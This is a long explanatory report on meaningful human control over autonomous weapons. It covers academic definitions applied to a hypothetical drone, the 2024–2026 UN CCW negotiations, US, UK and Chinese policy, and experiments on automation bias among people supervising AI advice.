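They also use a test of control by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. The drone's crew can prevent the strike by not launching. But launching produces the outcome they want, a destroyed enemy tank and no dead civilians, only if the farmland stays relevantly similar to their picture of it for half an hour. The less complete their picture is, the less confident they can be that the farmland will stay similar to it.

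Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, agree that no single formula works but set no default level. They require users to have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place of use and to exercise their own judgement and intent in each attack. Three kinds of limit can help:

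- limits on the weapon, such as its types of target, its area and duration of search, and a mechanism that deactivates it if it malfunctions;
- limits on the environment, such as barriers, warning signs and exclusion zones that keep civilians out;
- supervision by people who can intervene.

If the enemy can jam the link to the operator, the other two kinds of limit must be stricter. But Boulanin and colleagues do not accept work done beforehand as a substitute for control at the point of use, so they would reject DiNapoli's suggestion that thorough design and testing can make up for a missing operator.

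Boulanin and colleagues regard tanks as typical military objects that raise fewer concerns than vehicles civilians might also use. They accept that a weapon aimed at objects might not need a supervisor in narrow circumstances where the other limits make it sufficiently certain that no protected people are at risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the tank as a vehicle with people inside, and this difference explains much of their disagreement with Boulanin and colleagues about the drone.

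Supervision also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, N<sub>v</sub> is the number of vehicles, and N<sub>p</sub> is the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and twenty such drones need 41. An army that launches hundreds of drones is unlikely to staff them at that ratio.

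Kwik reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and arranged their common elements in the order a commander would need them. The first is awareness, which means that the person who decides to deploy the weapon must understand it, the place of use and how the two will interact, including what the enemy might do to deceive it. The commander then chooses whether to use the weapon at all, a choice Kwik calls the ultimate form of human control. After that, the commander can restrict the targets, area and time, close a road or keep a radio link. Awareness and these restrictions let the commander predict the weapon's effects, and it is fair to hold the commander accountable for what was predictable.

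The sequence is Kwik's main addition. A commander who does not understand the drone's software cannot set sensible limits for it and should not deploy it. But Kwik looked for common ground among the sources, so the framework helps least where they conflict. For example, many of them stress the ability to abort, while Kwik treats a link to the drone as one form of control among several.

### Verdicts on the drone

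None of these authors judged this drone. The table applies their conditions to three versions of it, assuming a well-tested weapon, a trained crew and a commander who accepts responsibility. In the second version, a supervisor watches the drone's video and can abort the attack. In the third, troops have closed off a stretch of desert and made sure no civilians are in it.

| Account | Farmland, no link | Farmland, supervisor can abort | Closed desert, no link |
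|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Possibly, if the photographs are enough to judge that the strike is lawful | Yes | Yes |
| Roff and Moyes | No, unless software can break off the attack in time | Yes, if the supervisor has time to act | Only if software can break off the attack in time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, if it would dive despite a family beside the tank | Yes, if the supervisor would notice the family and abort | Doubtful, because it might attack a surrendering crew |
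| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | No, because a veto is not an approval | No, because nobody approves the target |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Probably not | Possibly, with tight limits on area and time | Yes, in narrow circumstances |
| Kwik | Only if the commander can predict the effects for the full half hour | Probably | Probably |

Most of these differences come from two disagreements. One is whether an empty landscape can make up for a missing link. The other is whether the people in the tank are owed a human decision, or at least a chance to surrender, even when no civilian is in danger.

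### Vagueness and overlap with existing law

Two governments could endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about most of that table. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Ekelhof adds on the ICRC blog that abstract concepts are little use if they ignore how armed forces operate. The United States objects that a focus on "control" would obscure the real problems, and Cummings, the robotics professor, rejects the concept altogether.

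The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), by the law lecturer Masoud Zamani, finds an ambiguity in Article 36's original paper. That paper treated meaningful human control both as a principle it asked the UK to commit to and develop, and as a test for which weapons the UK should never build. Zamani also criticises a list of elements that states submitted to the UN in 2024, because it mixes legal duties with technical features such as the ability to change a weapon's mission. Some munitions cannot return once activated, but it is relatively easy to establish who is accountable for them because a person activated them.

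A related objection is that the concept adds nothing. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem another requirement would solve if a weapon can already comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. They report three answers. The first is that there might be nobody to hold accountable after a malfunction. The second is that people ought to make some moral judgements themselves, even if machines could make them lawfully. The third is that a weapon that normally operates lawfully could attack many wrong targets if it fails. Roff and Moyes give a fourth answer that is harder to dismiss. Existing law relies on terms such as "attack", and a promise to obey the law means little if new technology can stretch what those terms cover.

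Defenders can also reply that the law of war already depends on open terms. Commanders must act as a "reasonable" person would, and the civilian harm they expect must be "proportionate". Boulanin and colleagues stress that nobody can put a number on the relation between civilian harm and military advantage, yet armed forces train people to judge it. Manuals, training, investigations and court cases have given such words a core meaning that people can apply. "Control" has a similar history. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates. Lawyers also use tests of "effective" and "overall" control to decide when a state is responsible for what a private armed group does.

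This reply is only partly convincing. Proportionality at least specifies what a commander must compare, whereas "meaningful" does not. Practice can make a term precise only if outsiders can examine cases, and armed forces keep many details of their strikes secret. Zamani argues that meaningful human control works better as a framework for rules and oversight than as a standard for decisions in battle, and would use it mainly to shape weapon reviews and design safeguards.

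Even so, the vagueness objection applies much more to the bare phrase than to the detailed accounts. For example, a rule that a supervisor must be able to abort every attack is clear enough. People disagree about whether to adopt it, and clearer wording would not end that disagreement.

### How the work changes the operator

Several of these accounts warn that operators may trust a machine too much, and recommend training and better design. Schwarz argues that working with AI weapons causes a more serious problem by eroding the operator's moral agency. Drawing on Fischer and Ravizza, Schwarz takes moral agency to require that people see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee what may happen, and make the decision through a process that is their own.

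Schwarz sees three threats to meaningful human control. The first is cognitive. Sharkey distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from the fast, automatic reasoning people use for everyday tasks. When people reason automatically, they fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore doubt and missing evidence, and they are more likely to do this when a fast machine offers them an answer. The second threat is that operators often cannot follow how the software reached its answer. For instance, one network learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The third is speed. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. A soldier still decides whether to shoot, but chooses from a list of objects that the software has picked out.

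The supervisor in the middle column of the table is clearly at risk of this kind of erosion. After watching fifty correct dives, the supervisor has good reason to trust the next one and has had little recent practice in doubting them. A sharper picture won't help someone who has stopped asking whether the tank should be attacked. Requiring approval instead of a veto doesn't help much either, since approving can become just as automatic.

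Schwarz's argument is mainly philosophical, and the studies Schwarz cites concern computer-based decision aids rather than crews observed over months of war. The argument also needs a comparison with people who have no such aids, because soldiers entering a room with rifles have no time to deliberate either. It applies most strongly to rapid, repeated approvals and less to a crew that spends a morning planning a single launch, though planning software may shape that crew's thinking too. If Schwarz is right, an operator who passes a test in January may no longer be in meaningful control in June, even with the same weapon and rules.

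### Which conditions anyone can check

Inspectors can test many of the conditions before a weapon enters service. They can measure how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank in different light and weather, whether it stays inside its square, whether it stops after thirty minutes and how quickly it responds to an abort command. They can test operators' knowledge of the weapon's limits and check that the orders name a responsible commander. They can partly test tracking with staged scenes. These results are reliable only in circumstances similar to those of the tests.

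Other conditions can change during the search. A crew can't know before launch whether a car will turn into the farmland, whether the link will keep working, whether the supervisor will be paying attention and have time to act, or whether a string of strikes will still count as one attack. The crew can keep checking at least some of this if it has a link. Otherwise it can check nothing after launch and has to allow for changes beforehand by choosing a smaller square, a shorter search or a closed road.

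A few conditions cannot be measured. No test can establish whether an operator truly weighed the lives at stake, whether a commander who signed the order has accepted responsibility for it, or whether the drone would respond to every reason that would make its commander hold fire. Testers can only record indirect evidence, such as how long the operator studied the image. Measurement also cannot settle how much predictability or information is enough. Roff and Moyes regard that as a political choice, which governments will make differently according to their interests.

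## What governments have agreed and what their policies require

Governments negotiate over human control mainly in the CCW, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent 30 days in formal meetings working out "a set of elements of an instrument". The group's mandate did not specify what kind of instrument this would be or whether it would be binding.

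The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, based the work on a single draft, which he kept revising. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, followed by the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The official date of adoption is 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair had proposed to "stop the clock".

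### The draft of December 2025

Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" had to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons complied with international law. States were to achieve this through five measures, among others:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and pays due regard to ethics;
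- effects that the users can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself, for example through machine learning during use, unless a human intervenes;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, with only military objects as targets.

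None of these measures requires a person to approve an engagement. They don't require a radio link either, because a timer that disables the weapon would satisfy the fourth. The munition launched at 10:00 to hunt for radars could meet all five, provided its crew could foresee well enough the effects of a strike anywhere in the area.

Most of the draft's themes survived until September, but several clauses did not.

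| December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgement" |
| Compliance with international law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrowed to the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | The final text still restricts them |
| No significant change to the mission without a human | Survived in some form as paragraph 36(d) |
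| Due regard for ethical considerations | Absent from the final text |
| Only military objects as targets | Gone by July |
| No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law | The chair removed this on 3 September |
| Rules to cover design and development as well as use | The final text mentions neither design nor development |
| No mention of predictability or reliability | The July draft required both, the final text neither |

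Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The group still considers the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The chair explained one of these deletions, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). The clause on manufacture and transfer used "shall", which some delegations rejected as treaty language. Changing it to "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. The chair therefore removed the clause and left the matter to any future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this but did not block the text.

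The change in which law weapons must comply with may be larger than it looks. The United States proposed the phrase about armed conflict, which echoes the convention's preamble, and Britain supported it. Panama and Bangladesh had argued for a broader reference because human rights law and other rules may also apply. Human Rights Watch reads the final version as covering humanitarian law alone. The difference would matter most outside war, for example if a police force acquired a weapon that an army had developed.

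### "Control and human judgement"

The December draft applied "human" to both judgement and control. In the last week of talks, the chair reversed the order of the two terms, so "human" is now next to judgement only. The change pleased Israel, whose delegate said the old phrase "strongly invites" a reading in which a human must control the weapon throughout its operation (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Israel wanted the wording to leave room for people to exercise judgement through the weapon's design and settings, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

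Britain supported the new order for a related reason. Portugal had argued that control is inherently human, and the British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of a broader set of controls. On this view, a person judges the likely effects of an attack and then acts on that judgement through controls on both people and machines. A software limit on the search area would be one such control. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended attaching "human" to both words.

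According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked at an earlier consultation whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before that stage begins. The draft that delegates debated in the final week let humans exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh worried that this wording could reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

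Singapore raised the opposite concern about a proposal, which it associated with Ireland, that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human probably cannot intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to a universal duty to intervene, but a weaker one to requiring a way to stop a drone that searches farmland for half an hour.

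Although the ICRC wants much stricter rules than Singapore does, it told the meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The delegations in this exchange argued mainly about whether the listed measures were compulsory, and few asked for a human in the loop.

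The ICRC insisted that all of the measures were required as a minimum. It noted that they set no maximum area or search time, and that two of them require only that users *can* do certain things. Canada answered that the measures are neither existing obligations nor cumulative, so states may choose among them according to the context. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. By Canada's reading, an army that adopts a time limit but no means of recalling the weapon may have done enough if the context justifies the choice, whereas the ICRC would say that the army has left out part of the minimum.

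By that stage the draft also no longer included the limit on the number of engagements. The chair's team apparently thought "scale" covered it, but the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. A numerical limit is easy to check, and it would also have addressed Roff and Moyes's concern that a single legal judgement might come to cover a long series of strikes.

### Testing and predictability

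The December draft called on states to make sure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The means included testing, with realistic simulations of operational use, and training for commanders and operators. The draft set no requirements for how predictable or reliable the weapon itself had to be.

The July draft went further. As described in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required that the identification, selection and engagement functions be "adequately predictable and reliable", demanded traceability and explainability, and called for testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC considered these provisions essential to meaningful human control, because a commander can't limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

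Delegates then disagreed over the wording. According to a UN transcript, the chair removed "adequate" because some found it ambiguous, and extended the predictability clause from the weapon's operation to its effects. France, Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" restored. Without such a word, the clause might seem to require perfect prediction, but restoring one would still not give testers a way to determine how much predictability was enough.

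Britain objected to "traceable" for a different reason (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Its delegate said the term usually refers to reconstructing an AI system's life cycle, data and decision logic, not to finding the person accountable for a weapon. Britain suggested referring only to explainability. It also wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other methods may establish how a weapon will perform.

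Ukraine defended the stricter wording while it was fighting a war, which suggests that testing requirements don't appeal only to states far from a front line. Its delegate argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, because the right form of human control depends on them. Ukraine also wanted to keep predictability and reliability, arguing that any responsible commander has an interest in both.

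On 3 September the chair kept the disputed terms and added clarifications, but the report that the group adopted a day later omitted the terms. According to the chair, the final measures are based instead on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The chair had defended that wording earlier in the week by saying that actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

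The two standards can give different results. If a manufacturer supplies a clear manual that no operator reads, the weapon's effects can be understood even though no operator understands them. A weapon may also be easy to understand but unreliable, such as a drone that mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank and whose manual says so. The deleted clause would at least have given a future standard something to measure, but neither version included an error rate, a test method or a body with the power to refuse approval.

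### Which weapons paragraph 25 covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report applies to weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if it "is capable of" performing all three targeting functions "in a way that results in loss of life" and needs no human operator to step in.

A United Nations transcript records how the chair explained these words before the adoption. "Is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the reference to loss of life. The designer's purpose and the weapon's primary function don't matter, and the group had considered and rejected proposals based on them. A munition that usually destroys unoccupied equipment is therefore covered if it is capable of killing someone in an autonomous attack.

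The emphasis on capability also produces an odd result for weapons with several settings. C-RAM, the US Army's anti-rocket gun, can fire without approval, so it would seem to remain a lethal autonomous weapon system even while a soldier approves every shot, assuming its fire can kill. One advantage is that a state could not exempt a weapon from the rules by describing its normal use.

The chair also settled a question that the June draft had raised about groups of targets. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that attacks only such a group is outside the characterisation, but limiting a weapon to a category of targets, within which it decides what to strike, does not exclude it. Approval to strike any armoured vehicle in an area marked on a map, for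 example, would not take a weapon outside the characterisation. This distinction matches Sari's reading of the June draft.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari finds the characterisation a mixed success. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. In Sari's example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The later wording, "operating together", is looser, although the chair maintained that it means the same thing.

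In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is best placed may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so Sari concludes that it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon. Read literally, "capable" could also cover equipment that only might contribute to an attack, which states might then have to review as part of a weapon. Sari does not think a broad definition is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether governments intended this consequence. Uncertainty about what belongs to the weapon would also make such a system harder to certify, because a certificate has to identify what it covers.

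### Rival readings of the same text

Shortly before the report's adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as restating only duties that already bind a given state. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 obliges states to review new weapons, and its delegate said that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations.

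Türkiye reads paragraph 36(d) more specifically, as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, including to navigate and to protect itself. Self-protection could be a large exception. If a commander authorises a drone in advance to defend itself, it might attack an air-defence crew that was never a target of its mission, and Türkiye could argue that the mission had not changed.

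Russia told a preparatory meeting a few days later that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian advantages. If each state chooses what the duty of human control requires, the duty is hard to break unless another rule of humanitarian law limits that choice.

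Austria warned the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches". Its delegate regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute to a text the group had worked on for three years, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria still considered agreement on the core elements a real achievement and wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin. In its view, another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve what the experts could not.

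Their statements show that all of these governments could accept the same report because it confirms that humans must be involved in complying with the law, which none of them disputes, and leaves each state to interpret how much involvement is required. Before the adoption, France described the report as a compilation of elements and reminded colleagues that it was not a treaty.

### Two limits the ICRC wants to add

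The ICRC told governments in August that the July draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations but lacked two essential rules. One would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

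The other rule would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. It would exclude objects that are military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, such as a truck that soldiers have taken over, because they can become civilian again before the strike.

These rules would still allow a drone that searches farmland for tanks. Its target profile describes a vehicle, so the proposed ban on targeting people would not seem to cover it, even though there are people inside. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require human approval for the same target. The ICRC's rules are easier to check, because testers can examine a target profile before the weapon leaves the factory, but they give less protection to a tank crew that wants to surrender.

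### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties, but this majority of about 55 per cent was not enough to start negotiations under the convention.

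The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The talks collapsed just before five in the morning, after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

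Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons will continue until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reports that nations made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

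States are now supposed to draft a text as well as discuss the issue. But the consensus rule still applies, so the governments that prevented a treaty mandate can also prevent a strict text. For at least two years, then, armed forces' duties will come from existing law and their own governments' policies.

### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that designers must build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...".

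The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, suggest priorities, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target. The GPS-guided bomb from the F-16 is semi-autonomous by this definition. A homing missile that locks on after launch also qualifies, if the crew uses tactics that make it likely to find only the target they selected.

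The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities. Its scope is therefore narrower than the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons, which includes mines.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The United States explained to the UN expert group in 2018 that the word is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon, mission and function. It added that judgement over the use of force does not mean manual control of the weapon. People may exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a system that then picks its own targets. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy when the 2023 version came out, repeated in 2025 that the directive requires no human in the loop. The text supports this, because it sets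 out a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without an operator.

#### Testing rules

The directive gives much more detail about testing than about judgement. It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, as well as realistic trials, to establish "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input.

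Suppose the crew allowed the munition launched at 10:00 an hour. Under this last rule, if it has found no radar by 11:00, it must stop or contact the crew before going on. If it finds a radar at 10:40, the directive doesn't require it to contact anyone about that radar.

Designers must also reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, protect the weapon against tampering and hacking, and provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. When engineers change the software after its initial operational tests, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. If machine learning alters how the system operates, the system must go through testing again.

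#### Senior review and exemptions

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

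Before development, senior reviewers check that the design allows appropriate judgement, can keep engagements within the commander's limits and addresses the risk of failure. They also check that there is an adequate test plan and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the weapon has shown these capabilities in tests, and for suitable training, doctrine and a full legal review. A later change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures can trigger a new senior review if it fundamentally alters the level of risk.

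Four categories are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

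A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision falls in the second category. The farmland drone fits none of the exempt categories because it attacks tanks on its own without a supervisor, so it would need both reviews. If it were approved, the army could use it without anyone confirming the target. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgement. If the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform fails, for example because of jamming, the weapon must not select new targets by itself.

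The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. This makes sense in a war, when the military may need to respond quickly to an enemy's new weapon. It also means that the senior review is easiest to waive when commanders are most eager to field a weapon.

The directive comes closer to certification than the UN report does, because named officials must approve a particular weapon based on test evidence. But the officials belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the terms "sufficient", "appropriate" and "adequate" let them decide what standard it must meet. The directive is also an internal policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress or the consent of another state.

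### The United Kingdom and China

British policy is similar but uses a different key phrase. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence, opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. The ministry did not think this always required real-time supervision. If hypersonic missiles attacked a ship, for example, its defences might have to open fire faster than a human could react, and people could then exercise control by setting the system's limits in advance. Britain takes the same position in Geneva, where it argues for "control and human judgement".

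China has called for a ban on a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2018 working paper for the UN group listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it acts without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it starts, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it can learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five. Phalanx is outside the class because its crew can switch it off, and so is a Harpy, because it attacks only signals on a fixed list.

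In a 2022 paper, China distinguished such "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, the second condition is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09. A drone that nobody can recall would fail it, however small its search area and however good its test results. But the drone would not be "unacceptable" either if it could distinguish a tank from a tractor and did not learn during flight. Most weapons without a working communications link therefore fall into neither category.

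## How well people supervise weapons under test conditions

A rule that a person must approve a strike, or be able to stop it, protects civilians only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Most researchers who have tested whether people notice these errors used decision-support systems. Fewer have studied a supervisor who watches several vehicles act and steps in when needed.

### Four ways supervision fails

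Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It causes errors of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a tractor that the software has labelled a tank, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. People develop this bias easily because checking a mostly reliable machine takes time and seldom changes the result. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the machine can therefore make its supervisor more prone to these errors, although the human and machine together may still make fewer mistakes.

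The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is sound. People may do this because they have seen the machine make a mistake, can't see how it reached its advice, or would rather trust themselves when the stakes are high. Aversion can also kill civilians, for instance if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school.

Loss of vigilance means that a person's attention fades during a long watch for something rare. Suppose software proposes a target every five seconds and is wrong once in 200 times. A mistake then appears about every 17 minutes, and even an operator who distrusts the software may miss it because they are bored or tired.

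Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around a vehicle, what it means and what will probably happen next. Someone who flies a drone by hand has to keep this knowledge up to date, because every movement of the controls depends on it. A supervisor can let it lapse while the drone flies itself, but must rebuild it when something goes wrong, when there may be the least time to do so.

People can fail by accepting wrong output or by rejecting correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring how often they leave correct output alone as well as how many errors they catch. Counting only caught errors would give a perfect score to an operator who rejects every proposal, including the correct ones.

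### Volunteers and wrong advice

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and with some of the aeroplane's features partly or wholly hidden.

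In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described in the instructions as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. In the control rounds, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

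Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The differences are modest, and people with more experience of AI may also differ in other ways. Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and the rates show how much people relied on AI but not how often it misled them.

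Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the damage more directly by giving people random advice. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of twelve trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

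The first experiment had 135 university students, and the second had 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. The students' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8%. For the online group, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

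The online group had good reason to defer to the robot because they believed it was better at the task, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. They also had little chance to find out that its advice was random. Nobody told them which answers were right, and a person who is right 65% of the time would disagree with even a perfect robot about four times in twelve, so six disagreements gave them little warning.

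Participants also could not look at the symbol again, so they had to rely on their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. Those who gave in had been less confident of their first answer than those who held out. Holbrook et al. did not include a human adviser, so their results don't show whether people would have given in as readily to a colleague.

### Military participants

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aeroplane task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the nine-country survey who had also attended university. To test for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

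When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to it was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a member of the public, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and practice scores. Adjusting for practice scores matters because people who do barely better than chance have more reason to take advice. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public.

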